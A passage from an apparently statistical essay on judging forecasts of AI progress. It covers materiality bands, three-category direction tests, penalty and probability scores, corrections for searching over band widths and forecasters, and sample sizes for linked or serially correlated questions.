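| 5 | 5, 1 | 5, 1 | 100% | 72% | 0.17 |
| 10 | 5, 1 | 4, 2 | 83% | 61% | 0.33 |
| 20 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 100% | 50% | 0.05 |
| 30 | 2, 4 | 3, 3 | 83% | 50% | 0.20 |

A band can therefore make an untestable record testable. Without one, the survey's perfect score is not evidence of skill. With a 20-point band, respondents correctly separated three large rises from three small ones, which random sorting would do one time in 20. I wouldn't make much of this result, because it is the best from six band widths and one of the three "flat" calls was too easy. That call was that public concern would not jump from 0.45% to over 20%, and hardly anybody would have got it wrong. Leaving that measure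 out raises the p-value to 0.10.

If the band gets wide enough, every change becomes flat and the test is useless again, this time because a forecaster who always says "flat" is always right. Suppose a share $\phi$ of both calls and outcomes is flat and the rest divides evenly between up and down. Chance agreement is then

$$P^* = \phi^2 + \frac{(1-\phi)^2}{2}$$

This is 50% with no band, 33% when a third of cases are flat, and 66% when 80% are.

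A wide band also leaves few material changes to judge. Suppose rises and falls are equally common, and a forecaster calls 70% of changes correctly, whatever their size. The binomial test detects this skill 81% of the time with 40 changes, 56% if the band leaves 24 material changes, and 15% if it leaves 10. If the verdict goes from "skilled" to "not significant" as the band widens, the smaller number of cases may be the only reason.

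### Two records with the same hits

Records C and D are also invented, and rises and falls are equally likely in both. Each forecaster made 40 calls and got 28 right, which gives a binomial p-value of 0.008. A band then marks 16 of the 40 outcomes as flat.

| | Record C | Record D |
|---|---|---|
| Material changes called correctly | 20 of 24 | 14 of 24 |
| Small changes called correctly | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
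| All changes called correctly | 28 of 40 | 28 of 40 |

The simplest treatment is to drop the flat outcomes and check whether the forecaster got the direction right when something material happened. Forecaster C did so 83% of the time (p = 0.0008) and Forecaster D 58% of the time (p = 0.27). If each forecaster did equally well on rises and falls, the exact test, which allows for uneven calls, gives p-values of 0.002 for C and 0.34 for D.

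So forecaster C was good at predicting large changes and no better than a coin on small ones, while most of forecaster D's advantage came from changes too small to count. A record like D's isn't necessarily luck, since the probability of getting 14 or more out of 16 right by flipping a coin is only 0.002. It could come from a measure that drifts predictably by small amounts and occasionally jumps unpredictably. Whether D's skill is useful depends on what the forecasts are used for.

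At large changes, C's result (20 out of 24) is significant and D's (14 out of 24) isn't, but that doesn't establish that C is better than D. A direct comparison of the two gives a one-tailed p-value of 0.055.

The second treatment counts every flat outcome as a miss. It suits someone who acts on each call and gains only if a material move follows in the predicted direction. That happened after 50% of C's calls and 35% of D's. The benchmark for these rates is 30%, because a coin flipper would on average get half of the 24 material changes right and none of the 16 flat outcomes. Against that benchmark, and taking the number of flat outcomes as given, the p-values for C and D are again 0.0008 and 0.27. An evaluator who counts flat outcomes as misses but keeps a 50% benchmark would get a p-value of 0.56 for C and miss considerable skill.

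The third treatment makes "flat" a category that the forecaster can also call. It answers a harder question, which is whether the forecaster could tell in advance both that a material change was coming and which way it would go. This requires the sizes of the forecasts. Suppose the band also turns 16 of each forecaster's calls into "flat", with these results:

| | C: rise | C: flat | C: fall | D: rise | D: flat | D: fall |
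|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called "up" | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Called "flat" | 3 | 10 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Called "down" | 1 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Forecaster C now has 26 hits and forecaster D has 16, compared with 13.6 (34%) expected by chance. Forecaster D's "up" calls preceded rises and falls equally often, as did the "down" calls, so neither helped predict which way a measure would move. D did slightly better than chance because of a weak ability to predict whether a measure would change materially or stay flat.

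The band can also go around the forecast instead of the reference value. Sitthiyot and Holasut count a call as correct only if the direction is right and the outcome is within a distance $x$ of the forecast. If a measure was at 0%, the forecast is −0.25% and the outcome is +0.25%, the call is wrong even when $x$ is 0.5 points, because the direction was wrong. Unlike with a materiality band, widening this band can only add hits. Oddly, if a forecaster predicts a rise and the measure rises more than $x$ beyond the forecast, Sitthiyot and Holasut record the same error as if the forecaster had predicted a fall. The AI Digest median for Cybench, which was 20 points too low, would be such an error for any $x$ below 20.

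### The Pesaran–Timmermann test with three categories

The three-category test, which Pesaran and Timmermann used for the French survey, again asks whether the hit rate exceeds chance agreement. Let $\pi_{ij}$ be the probability that the forecaster calls category $i$ and category $j$ occurs. Let $\pi_{i\cdot}$ be the overall probability of calling $i$, and $\pi_{\cdot i}$ the overall probability that $i$ occurs. The null hypothesis is

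$$\sum_{i=1}^{3} \pi_{ii} = \sum_{i=1}^{3} \pi_{i\cdot}\,\pi_{\cdot i}$$

Independence requires $\pi_{ij} = \pi_{i\cdot}\pi_{\cdot j}$ in all nine cells of a three-by-three table. Once the row and column totals are known, four cells can still vary freely, so independence imposes four restrictions, while the Pesaran–Timmermann null imposes one. A two-by-two table has only one free cell, so the two hypotheses coincide there.

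An invented table of 36 calls satisfies the weaker hypothesis but not the stronger one:

| | Rise | Flat | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called "up" | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Called "flat" | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Called "down" | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The hit rate is 12 out of 36, exactly what chance would give, so the Pesaran–Timmermann statistic is zero. But no fall followed an "up" call, and no rise followed a "down" call. Anyone worried about a fall would have found these forecasts very useful. The chi-squared test, which uses all nine cells, gives a statistic of 18 and a p-value of about 0.001.

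The chi-squared test still does not account for whether forecasts are in the right direction. Eransus and Novales (2014), in *A statistical test for forecast evaluation under a discrete loss function*, show the weaknesses of this test and the Pesaran–Timmermann test with three invented forecasters and four categories: large fall, small fall, small rise and large rise. One forecaster always gets the sign wrong, one always gets the sign right but the size wrong, and one always gets both right. The chi-squared statistic is identical for all three. The Pesaran–Timmermann statistic distinguishes the perfect forecaster but gives the other two the same strongly negative value.

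In practice, the statistic is easy to calculate. Anatolyev and Kosenok, in *Tests in contingency tables as regression tests*, show that in large samples the test is equivalent to a t-test in a regression on a constant. One way to set this up is to calculate for each call

$$d = h - b - a + P^*$$

where $h$ is 1 for a hit and 0 otherwise, $b$ is the share of outcomes in the category the forecaster called, and $a$ is the share of calls in the category that occurred. The average of $d$ is the hit rate minus chance agreement. Dividing it by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of $d$ over $\sqrt{n}$, gives a statistic that is approximately standard normal under the null.

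A correctly called rise in record C has $d = 1 - 0.3 - 0.3 + 0.34 = 0.74$. The average over all 40 calls is 0.31 with a standard error of 0.077, so the statistic is 4.0. For record D, the average is 0.06, the standard error is 0.076, the statistic is 0.79 and the p-value is 0.21.

| Treatment of flat outcomes | Chance hit rate | Record C | Record D |
|---|---|---|---|
| No band | 50% | 70%, p = 0.008 | 70%, p = 0.008 |
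| Dropped | 50% | 83%, p = 0.0008 | 58%, p = 0.27 |
| Counted as misses | 30% | 50%, p = 0.0008 | 35%, p = 0.27 |
| Third category | 34% | 65%, p < 0.001 | 40%, p = 0.21 |

Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Testing Dependence Among Serially Correlated Multi-Category Variables*, note that evaluators must drop any category with no cases from the test. For the best score on an AI benchmark, this nearly always means dropping "fall", which leaves a test of whether forecasters can tell large rises from small ones. That can be a real skill, but it is not quite skill at predicting direction.

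### Penalizing opposite calls more than near misses

Most people would say that calling "down" before a rise is a worse error than calling "flat", but simple scores treat the two errors alike. One such score is the percentage correct, which Environment Canada's *Information on Contingency Tables* gives as the standard score for the agency's long-range forecasts of below-normal, normal and above-normal conditions. Kluepfel (2004), in *Equitable Skill Score Use in the U.S. National Weather Service*, points out that the three-category Heidke and Peirce scores don't give credit for near misses either.

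The Gerrity score penalizes a "down" call before a rise more than a "flat" call. With three categories, it is the average of two two-category Peirce scores, one for "rise" against everything else and one for "fall" against everything else. Before a rise, a "down" call is an error in both two-by-two tables, while a "flat" call is an error only in the first, because in the second it counts as a correct forecast of no fall.

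In the table of 36 calls, the forecaster said "up" before 6 of the 12 rises and before 6 of the 24 other outcomes. The first Peirce score is 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25. The second is the same by symmetry, so the Gerrity score is also 0.25, even though the hit rate is no better than chance. Record C scores 0.52 and record D scores 0.05.

The same score can be written as points for each cell, averaged over all calls. When the three outcomes are equally common, Kluepfel gives these points:

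| | Rise | Flat | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called "up" | 1.25 | −0.25 | −1 |
| Called "flat" | −0.25 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Called "down" | −1 | −0.25 | 1.25 |

Across the 36 calls, the 12 hits earn a total of 15 points and the 24 near misses lose 6, which leaves 9 points, or an average of 0.25 per call. A correct "flat" earns less than a correct call of a rise or fall because "flat" can never be wrong by two categories. Someone who always says "flat" or always says "up" averages zero.

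The points depend on how common each outcome is. Developmental Testbed Center's *Multicategorical Skill Scores* describes how to calculate them from the frequencies in the sample, but doing so creates a problem for AI measures. If 30 of 40 outcomes are rises, 8 are flat and 2 are falls, a correct "up" call earns 0.19 points and a correct "down" call earns 11. One lucky "down" call would earn as many points as 57 correct "up" calls. The score is designed to reward correct forecasts of rare events, but with only two falls it is mostly noise. The US National Weather Service also found the score volatile in small samples and, according to Kluepfel, adjusted the points to reduce the volatility.

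Eransus and Novales let the user choose the penalties. Their test compares the average penalty with the average that would result if calls and outcomes were unrelated. In one of their examples, a forecaster always gets the sign right and the size wrong. If the penalty is 1 for that error and 2 or 3 for a wrong sign, depending on the size of the miss, the average penalty is 1, compared with 1.5 for unrelated calls, so the forecasts count as useful. If the penalty for getting only the size wrong is 1.75, the averages are 1.75 and 1.69, so they don't. I find this approach honest because it makes the disagreement about what counts as useful explicit, but the penalties have to be fixed before anyone sees the record.

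They also claim that their test has more power. In simulations with 25 forecasts whose correlation with the outcomes was 0.4, it rejected the null 46% of the time, compared with 25% for the Pesaran–Timmermann test. Part of that advantage comes from rejecting too readily. With no correlation, it rejected 6.5% of the time at a nominal 5% level, compared with 4.5% for the Pesaran–Timmermann test. With only 10 forecasts, its false-positive rate was 8.4%.

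### Weighting hits by the size of the move

Scoring with points and penalties still treats every material change the same. For this reason, *The Promise and Peril of Generative AI* (2024), a study of GPT's company earnings forecasts, treats directional accuracy as a secondary measure. GPT's numerical forecasts implied the right direction 49.3% of the time, compared with 71.1% for human analysts. These hit rates don't show whether either did better on the more important changes.

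Economists became interested in the size of moves because investors care about it. In 1991, Leitch and Tanner compared the profits from forecasts with conventional error measures. *Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy*, by Granger and Pesaran, argues more generally for judging forecasts by the decisions people make with them. It works through a case with two states of the world and two possible actions, and considers when an investor could profit from predictable share prices after trading costs. These costs create a natural materiality band, because an investor who trades on a correctly predicted rise still loses money if the rise is smaller than the cost of trading.

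Blaskowitz and Herwartz (2011), in *On economic evaluation of directional forecasts*, recommend measures that use the sign and size of the actual move. The simplest version gives a correct call the size of the move as its score and gives a wrong call minus that size:

$$W = \sum_{t=1}^{n} s_t\,|y_t - y_{0,t}|, \qquad s_t = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the call was right} \\ -1 & \text{if the call was wrong} \end{cases}$$

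Suppose every material change in records C and D was 10 points and every small one was 2. Forecaster C gains 200 points and loses 40 on the material changes and breaks even on the small ones, for a total of 160. Forecaster D nets 40 points on the material changes and 24 on the small ones, for a total of 64. A perfect forecaster would get 272.

If each call were a coin flip, the total would average zero with a standard deviation equal to the square root of the sum of squared moves, here 49.6. Forecaster C's total is 3.2 standard deviations above zero (p-value about 0.0006), and forecaster D's is 1.3 above (p-value 0.10). This test gives the same verdicts as the band but doesn't require a threshold for what counts as a material move.

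Blaskowitz and Herwartz add that this kind of score is less sensitive to extreme forecasts than squared error is. The formula uses only the forecast's direction. Extreme outcomes can still have a large effect. If one of the 24 material changes had been 100 points instead of 10, that call would contribute over a quarter of the maximum total, and the test would be about as informative as one on 11 moves of equal size. AI revenue in dollars has this problem because the latest year's growth can exceed all earlier growth combined. Measuring the moves in logarithms reduces the effect.

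The weighted test in *Categorical Forecasts and Non-Categorical Loss Functions* takes account of the size of moves and works on both categorical forecasts and numerical forecasts turned into directions. By this test, professional forecasts of US economic growth had value up to two quarters ahead.

### Scoring probabilities at every threshold

If forecasters state probabilities, an evaluator can score them directly without turning them into calls. The Brier score for a yes-or-no event is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of a material rise scores $(0.7-1)^2 = 0.09$ if it happens and $0.7^2 = 0.49$ if it doesn't. Lower is better, and forecasters minimize their expected score by stating the probability they believe.

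With a band, there are two such events, a material rise and a material fall. Adding their Brier scores gives the ranked probability score for three categories:

$$\text{RPS} = (p_{\text{down}} - o_{\text{down}})^2 + (p_{\text{up}} - o_{\text{up}})^2$$

Here each $p$ is a stated probability and each $o$ is 1 if that outcome occurred and 0 otherwise. Like the Gerrity score, this score penalizes a forecast of the opposite direction more than a forecast that is off by one category. A forecaster who is certain of a rise gets a penalty of 1 if the outcome is flat and 2 if it is a fall. The score also distinguishes between forecasters who would make the same call. Suppose two people each give a 60% chance of a material rise, but one gives 30% to flat and 10% to a fall, while the other gives 10% to flat and 30% to a fall. If the measure rises, the first gets a penalty of 0.17 and the second 0.25,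 because the second put more probability on the opposite outcome.

Nothing limits the evaluator to two thresholds. Let $F(x)$ be the stated probability that the outcome will be at most $x$. At each threshold $x$, the Brier score is $(F(x) - 1)^2$ if the outcome was at or below $x$ and $F(x)^2$ if it was above. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the integral of these Brier scores over all thresholds, as scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules*, the documentation of a software package, sets out:

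$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\right)^2 dx$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}$ is 1 when the outcome $y$ is at or below the threshold $x$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose the best score on a benchmark is 40%. A forecaster gives a 25% chance that the best score in a year will be 50%, a 50% chance of 60%, and a 25% chance of 80%. The best score a year later is 70%.

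| Thresholds | Stated chance of being at or below | Actually at or below? | Brier score | Times width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 50% | 0 | no | 0 | 0 |
| 50% to 60% | 0.25 | no | 0.0625 | 0.625 |
| 60% to 70% | 0.75 | no | 0.5625 | 5.625 |
| 70% to 80% | 0.75 | yes | 0.0625 | 0.625 |
| 80% and above | 1 | yes | 0 | 0 |

The CRPS is the sum of the last column, 6.875 percentage points. If the forecaster had given a point forecast of 60%, the score would have been the absolute error, 10 points.

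The Brier score at the baseline of 40% is zero here, as it would be for anyone who was sure of a rise. So when a measure can't fall, the sign of the change doesn't test skill, even if forecasters give probabilities. Comparisons are useful at thresholds well above the baseline, where forecasters disagree and can be wrong. For the same reason, a CRPS measures skill only when the evaluator compares it with the CRPS of a reference forecast, such as a trend with a sensible range around it.

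Since the CRPS mixes several qualities, a forecaster can have a good average score with little discrimination ability. Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2024), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, split the average into miscalibration, discrimination ability and the uncertainty of the outcomes. Discrimination ability is closest to directional skill, and a forecaster who gave every benchmark the same well-calibrated distribution of gains would have none.

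If evaluators average over thresholds, they don't have to choose a band, but they still have to choose units. The method also needs a full distribution from each forecaster. LEAP collects three percentiles, so the evaluator has to fill in the rest, and the tails are mostly guesswork.

### Showing that skill is small

Forecaster D called 14 of 24 material changes correctly (p = 0.27). This is too few changes to tell whether D has skill at predicting large ones. The results are compatible with no skill but also with a good deal of it, since the upper 95% confidence limit for D's true hit rate is 75%.

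To conclude that skill is small, an evaluator needs an equivalence test, the same method that Singh uses to show that two models' scores are close. It reverses the burden of proof. The evaluator first states the smallest skill that would matter, say a hit rate of 65% where chance gives 50%. The null hypothesis is that the forecaster is at least that good, and the evaluator rejects it only if the upper confidence limit falls below 65%. (Strictly speaking, equivalence has a lower limit as well, but few people need to rule out forecasters who are reliably wrong.)

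If a forecaster's true hit rate is 50%, an evaluator needs about 65 independent material changes for an 80% chance of showing that the rate is below 65%, and about 150 for the same chance of showing that it is below 60%. A wide band leaves fewer cases to test, so "no skill at large changes" is among the hardest verdicts to establish.

The same test can also show that a statistically significant result is trivial. Record B, multiplied by 100 to give 4,000 calls, passed the Pesaran–Timmermann test with a Peirce score of 0.02 and an upper 95% limit of about 0.04. If the smallest useful score is 0.1, this forecaster has real skill, but too little to be useful.

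The XPT found no evidence that the median forecast beat trend extrapolation. By this standard, that finding leaves open how much better or worse the median forecast was. Settling that would require an interval for the difference in accuracy and a decision, made beforehand, about how large an advantage would be worth paying forecasters for.

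## False positives from chosen bands, linked questions and many forecasters

Suppose an evaluator tests a forecaster with no skill at ten band widths and reports only the width that gives the smallest p-value. Each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, meaning that it finds skill where there is none. If the ten tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be

$$1 - 0.95^{10} = 0.40$$

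The familywise error rate is the chance of any false positive in a set of tests (Hemerik 2026, *Multiple Testing*). For band widths it is lower than 40%, because the tests overlap. A change of 30 points is material at every width below 30, so it counts in most of the tests. In a long record where rises and falls are equally common, the ten widths might leave 100%, 90%, 80% and so on down to 10% of the changes after flat outcomes are dropped. The chance that at least one test passes is then about 17%.

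Medical researchers do something similar when they search for the level of a tumour marker that best separates patients who do well from those who do badly. Altman (1998), in *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints*, puts the false-positive rate of this method at around 40% and says that a reported p-value of 0.002 corresponds to a genuine 0.05. In one of the cancer studies he criticises, p-values of 0.022 and 0.003 become 0.29 and 0.06 after correction. *TMEM164 mRNA in Adult Glioblastoma*, a study of a gene in brain tumours, deliberately searches for the best cutpoint in the same way. In one group of patients, the best cutpoint gave a p-value of 0.004, which rose to 0.094 after correction. In another group, the best cutpoint made high activity of the gene look protective instead of harmful.

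### A permutation test for the best width

An evaluator who has already tried several widths can correct for the search by repeating it on shuffled data:

1. List all the widths and choose a test to run at each of them.
2. Run the test at every width on the real record and note the best result, which is either the largest statistic or the smallest p-value.
3. Shuffle the outcome changes among the forecasts. Each change keeps its size, so one shuffle determines which outcomes are flat at every width.
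4. Run the test at every width on the shuffled record and note the best result again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, for example 9,999.
6. Count the shuffles whose best result was at least as good as the real one. Add one, and divide by the number of shuffles plus one.

If 499 of 9,999 shuffles do at least as well as the real record, the corrected p-value is (499 + 1)/(9,999 + 1) = 0.05. Adding one counts the real record as one of the possible arrangements. *Permutation in genetic association studies with covariates* (2016) uses the same formula.

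The method works because at least one width passes a threshold exactly when the best width does. Shuffling each change as a unit also keeps the overlap between widths, so the evaluator doesn't have to estimate it. Brain researchers use the same method when they test thousands of points in a scan, and *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* shuffles complete images for this reason. The evaluator can also get a corrected p-value for every other width by comparing its result with the same list of best results, as *Permutation inference for the general linear model* describes.

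The six non-revenue measures in the AI Digest survey allow only 720 pairings of forecast changes with outcome changes, so every pairing can be checked. The lowest exact p-value was 0.05, with a 20-point band. Of the 720 pairings, 36 produce a p-value at least that low with some band, so the corrected p-value is also 0.05. Correcting for the choice of band did not raise the p-value because, with so few questions, no other width could have produced one below 0.17, however good the forecasts were.

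The corrected p-value changes to 0.20 if "best" means the largest Pesaran–Timmermann statistic. The statistic was 2.68, the maximum for six calls, at both 5 and 20 points, and 144 of the 720 pairings reach that value at one of those widths. The 5-point result was much easier to get by luck, since it only required the single "flat" call to match the single flat outcome, but the statistic is the same for both. *Power and Stability Properties of Resampling-Based Multiple Testing Procedures* describes both versions, which Westfall and Young proposed. The smallest p-value is the better choice for short records because it accounts for how easily each result could occur by luck.

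Counting hits also produces many ties between real and shuffled results. Step 6 counts every tie against the forecaster, which makes the test cautious. *Power improvements and exact shortcuts for closed permutation maxT testing* (2026) describes a less cautious version that adds a random number to the calculation. This version controls the error rate on average, but two evaluators with the same record could reach different verdicts.

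A shuffle test assumes that, if the forecasters had no skill, every shuffle would have been as likely as the real arrangement. Mixing revenue in dollars with benchmark scores in points violates this assumption, so an evaluator should shuffle within each measure or put the changes on a common scale first. Linked questions also violate it unless the evaluator shuffles them in groups.

### Fixing the width in advance

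An evaluator who chooses one band width before seeing any outcomes runs only one test and doesn't need to correct for multiple testing. The simplest way to prove that the choice came first is to publish a dated plan. The plan should state the band width and its unit, the reference forecast, the treatment of flat outcomes and the statistical test, since each can change the result.

Few people set the band in advance, at least in a neighbouring field. Singh audited 16 claims that a compressed AI model was equivalent to the original and found none where the researchers had stated in advance how large a difference would still count as equivalent. Five were reported in too little detail for anyone to check them numerically. Singh registered his own protocol before running the analyses it covered and dated any later amendments, which is sensible because plans often have gaps.

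*When AI Advisors Agree* (Ramdowar, 2026) gives an example of what goes wrong without a plan. This October preprint studies market forecasts made by AI, not forecasts about AI, but its methods apply to both. The 95% interval for one difference in forecast error ran from −1.70 to +0.72 percentage points, which fits inside a margin of 2 points but not 1. Ramdowar doesn't claim the difference is negligible, partly because nobody had chosen the 2-point margin beforehand.

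An evaluator who registers one band width can still publish the verdicts at other widths. Those verdicts need no correction for multiple testing as long as they only show how sensitive the main result is to the width, and nobody reports one of them as the main result instead. Passing at 10, 12 and 14 points is barely more evidence than passing at 12 alone, because nearly the same outcomes are material at all three widths.

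### Questions that one release can settle

A single model can raise several benchmark records at once. When OpenAI announced o3 during the AI Digest survey, the best reported scores on both FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified jumped. A forecaster who predicted "faster" on both would have been right twice because of one event.

The effective sample size measures how much information such outcomes contain. Code each hit as 1 and each miss as 0. Suppose there are $n$ calls, each with variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair of hits has correlation $\rho$. The variance of the hit rate has $n$ terms of $\sigma^2$ and $n(n-1)$ terms of $\rho\sigma^2$, all divided by $n^2$:

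$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat P) = \frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr)$$

With $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent calls, the variance would be $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

For 20 questions with a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size is 20/6.7, or about 3. Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps, because it cannot exceed $1/\rho$, which is 3.3 here.

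Suppose a forecaster gets 15 of those 20 calls right, when chance would give 10 on average. If the calls were independent, the hit rate would be 2.24 standard errors above chance, which is significant. Allowing for the correlation makes the standard error 2.6 times as large, so the hit rate is only 0.86 standard errors above chance, with a p-value of about 0.19.

The relevant correlation is between hits, and it depends on the forecaster's calls as well as the outcomes. If a release raises scores on all 20 benchmarks, a forecaster who called "faster" on all of them gets 20 hits. One who called "faster" on ten and "slower" on ten gets ten hits, and would also have got ten if progress had been slow everywhere. Links between the questions therefore make a lucky streak less likely for the second forecaster. Most AI forecasters are probably more like the first, since people who expect fast progress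 tend to expect it on every benchmark.

An evaluator needs outcomes from several dates to estimate $\rho$. If all the questions resolve on the same day, the evaluator can't tell whether a forecaster understood 20 benchmarks or guessed correctly about one release.

### Forecasts of the same measure over time

Outcomes can also be linked from one period to the next. If someone forecasts a benchmark a year ahead every month, successive outcomes share eleven months of progress, so one fast half-year can make several consecutive "faster" calls correct.

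Pesaran and Timmermann (2009) developed tests for data of this kind in *Testing Dependence Among Serially Correlated Multicategory Variables*. The table uses results from the 2006 working-paper version to show how often the original test, with two categories and a nominal 5% level, falsely indicated skill when forecasts were unrelated to the outcomes but each outcome resembled the one before. An autocorrelation of 0.8 means strong persistence from one period to the next.

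| Number of outcomes | No autocorrelation | Autocorrelation 0.5 | Autocorrelation 0.8 | 0.8, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.2% | 7.2% | 15.3% | 6.8% |
| 50 | 7.7% | 10.5% | 23.4% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 6.8% | 10.3% | 23.5% | 5.8% |
| 500 | 5.3% | 8.6% | 24.5% | 4.6% |

A longer record doesn't solve the problem, since the uncorrected test is still wrong about a quarter of the time with 500 outcomes.

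The correction starts by writing the test as a regression. Let $y_t$ be 1 if the measure rose in period $t$ and 0 otherwise, and let $x_t$ be 1 if the forecaster called "up". With two categories, the Pesaran–Timmermann statistic is nearly the same as the t-statistic on $\beta$ in

$$y_t = \alpha + \beta x_t + u_t$$

The corrected test adds the previous outcome and the previous call:

$$y_t = \alpha + \beta x_t + \gamma y_{t-1} + \delta x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

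Now $\beta$ measures whether the call helps predict the outcome beyond what the previous period already does. The evaluator can add earlier periods if necessary. Alternatively, the evaluator can keep the simpler regression and use Newey–West standard errors, which allow for correlation between errors in nearby periods. In the simulations this only partly worked, with false-positive rates of 10% to 15% in the smaller samples when persistence was strong. Combining both corrections worked best.

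The corrections can make real relationships harder to detect. With 100 persistent outcomes and a weak relationship between forecasts and outcomes, the test with added lags detected the relationship only 13.5% of the time. It also produces too many false positives in small samples with more categories. With 20 persistent outcomes and three categories (such as up, flat and down), its false-positive rate was 16%.

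Pesaran and Timmermann then applied the tests to professional forecasts of US economic growth from 1992 to 2005. The uncorrected tests found strong evidence that the forecasters could predict growth in the current year, however many categories the tests used. The corrected tests found robust evidence of this only with four categories, and they found no skill at predicting growth in the following year.

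In *Testing the value of directional forecasts in the presence of serial correlation*, Blaskowitz and Herwartz (2014) find that the chi-squared test and Fisher's exact test also produce too many false positives on such data. They propose a bootstrap, which estimates how much a statistic varies by calculating it on many artificial records instead of using a formula.

### Resampling whole releases or dates

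A bootstrap can also handle linked questions if it resamples them together. The evaluator groups all questions settled by the same model release into one block, draws as many blocks as there are in the record, with replacement, and calculates the hit rate minus chance agreement. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives an interval for the forecaster's advantage over chance. Blocks based on the resolution date are safer where it isn't clear which release settled a question, or where rival companies released models in response to one another.

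The choice of resampling block can greatly change the confidence interval. Ramdowar compared two ways of picking forecasts likely to have small errors, one based on calm recent prices and the other on agreement among the AI forecasters. Choosing the calmest quarter of assets gave an average error 2.34 percentage points lower than choosing the quarter with the most agreement. When Ramdowar resampled 232 individual assets, keeping each asset's four outcomes together, the 95% interval for this advantage was 0.80 to 4.26 points. Resampling 16 whole sectors and asset classes widened it to 0.04 to 5.68 points. Neither interval accounts for events that move every market at once, and excluding the earliest of the four forecast dates reduced the advantage to 0.02 points.

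Four dates are too few to show skill at the 5% significance level, no matter how many questions resolve on each date. If a forecaster without skill is equally likely to beat chance or fall short of it on each date, the probability of beating it on all four is 1/16, or 6.25%.

### How many outcomes a test needs

To plan an evaluation, one can calculate how many independent outcomes would give a test enough power. Let $q$ be the forecaster's true hit rate and suppose chance agreement is 50%. For a one-sided 5% test with 80% power, the requirement is approximately

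$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 \times 0.5 + 0.842\sqrt{q(1-q)}}{q - 0.5}\right)^2$$

The number 1.645 sets the false-positive rate and 0.842 sets the power. For a hit rate of 65%, the top line is 0.822 + 0.402 = 1.224, and dividing by 0.15 and squaring gives about 67. (The exact binomial test has slightly less power with 67 outcomes, about 78%.)

The last column of the next table assumes that questions resolve in batches of 20, with a correlation of 0.3 between hits in the same batch and none between batches.

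| True hit rate | Independent outcomes needed | Batches of 20 linked questions |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 153 | about 51 |
| 65% | 67 | about 22 |
| 70% | 37 | about 12 |
| 80% | 15 | about 5 |

A survey with 20 such questions resolving on one date each year would need 22 years to detect a 65% hit rate. Spreading the same number of questions over more dates would be much more efficient. The AI Digest survey had a single resolution date. A later section counts the AI questions that have resolved elsewhere.

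### Three hundred experts and one outcome

Adding forecasters doesn't increase the number of outcomes. Suppose 300 experts forecast the same benchmark, and 180 say "faster" while 120 say "slower". If progress turns out faster than the trend, 180 forecasts are correct, and a binomial test on the pooled forecasts gives a p-value of 0.0003. If progress turns out slower, only 120 are correct, and the same test shows that the experts did significantly worse than chance. The result is significant either way, even though there was only one outcome.

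The 300 answers give a precise estimate of what experts typically expect. To test whether those expectations are accurate, the evaluator should calculate one result per question, such as the group's median forecast or the share of experts who were right, and compare the results across questions. Greer's significant pooled result for the Wall Street Journal economists should be retested in the same way.

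Averaging similar forecasts also reduces variance less than averaging unrelated ones. Three of the seven AI forecasters in Ramdowar's study came in two versions, and the correlation between the two versions' forecasts ranged from 0.46 to 0.64. Averaging two unrelated forecasts of equal variance would halve the variance, but averaging each of these pairs reduced it by only 18% to 27%. Ramdowar averaged each pair first so that those three forecasters didn't count twice.

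### Picking the best forecaster afterwards

A large panel will nearly always contain somebody with an excellent record. If 300 people with no skill each flip a coin on 20 questions, about six of them will get at least 15 right, which is enough to pass the binomial test. There is an 83% chance that at least one gets 16 or more. A coin-flipper who gets 16 right has a hit rate of 80% and a p-value of 0.006, but should expect ten hits on the next 20 questions.

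The permutation test for the best band width also works for the best forecaster. The evaluator repeatedly shuffles the outcomes, scores every forecaster's calls against the same shuffled outcomes, and records the best score. Using the same shuffle for everyone preserves the similarities among forecasters, so a panel that mostly thinks alike gets a smaller correction than 300 independent guessers would.

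New questions provide a cleaner test. For example, LEAP's superforecasters earned that label in earlier contests, so luck in those contests can't inflate their record on AI. But anyone who picks out the most accurate superforecasters on the first batch of AI questions has to test them on the next batch.

In Ramdowar's study, even the best of the seven AI forecasters, picked after the results were known, had a larger average error than a forecast of no change. The forecasters' average errors ranged from 15.08 to 17.01 percentage points, compared with 14.99 for no change.

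### When the mean and the majority disagree

A group's forecast also depends on how the evaluator combines its members' forecasts. Suppose four of seven forecasters expect a measure to rise by 2 points and three expect it to fall by 10. A majority vote gives a forecast of "up", but the mean is −3.1 points, a forecast of "down".

Ramdowar's results show how much this can matter. The seven AI forecasters were versions of Google's Gemini models instructed to analyse investments from different perspectives. On four dates between April and July 2026, they forecast returns over roughly three months for 232 assets, mostly shares, giving 928 outcomes. Returns within half a percentage point of zero counted as flat. Ramdowar tested whether the group was right about direction more often when at least six of the seven agreed.

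| Group's call | At least six agree (436 cases) | Fewer agree (492 cases) | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the mean | 53.2% | 44.1% | 48.4% |
| Most common direction | 53.2% | 54.3% | 53.8% |

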